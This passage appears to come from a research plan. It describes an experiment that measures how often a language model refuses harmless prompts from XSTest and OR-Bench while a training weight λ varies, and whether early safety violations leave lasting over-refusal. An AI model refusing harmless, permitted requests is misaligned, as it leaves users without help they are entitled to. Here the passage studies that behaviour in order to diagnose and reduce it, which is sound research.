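At regular intervals, the researchers would record λ, how often the model refuses harmless prompts from *XSTest* and *OR-Bench*, and how often it answers dangerous ones unsafely. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a refusal rate of about 10%, each measurement would have a sampling error of about one percentage point, so a five-point difference between the two orders would be easy to see if results were reasonably consistent across seeds.

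If the basic update produces more refusals after the concentrated start and they disappear as λ falls, language models overshoot but recover. If the extra refusals remain long after λ has returned to its usual value, the model is stuck in the same way as a robot in inaction collapse. If the order matters no more under the adaptive rules than under the fixed one, early violations aren't the cause in this setting. The researchers could then repeat the runs with more harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. If refusals fall under every rule for λ, the training data is the better place to look for the cause.
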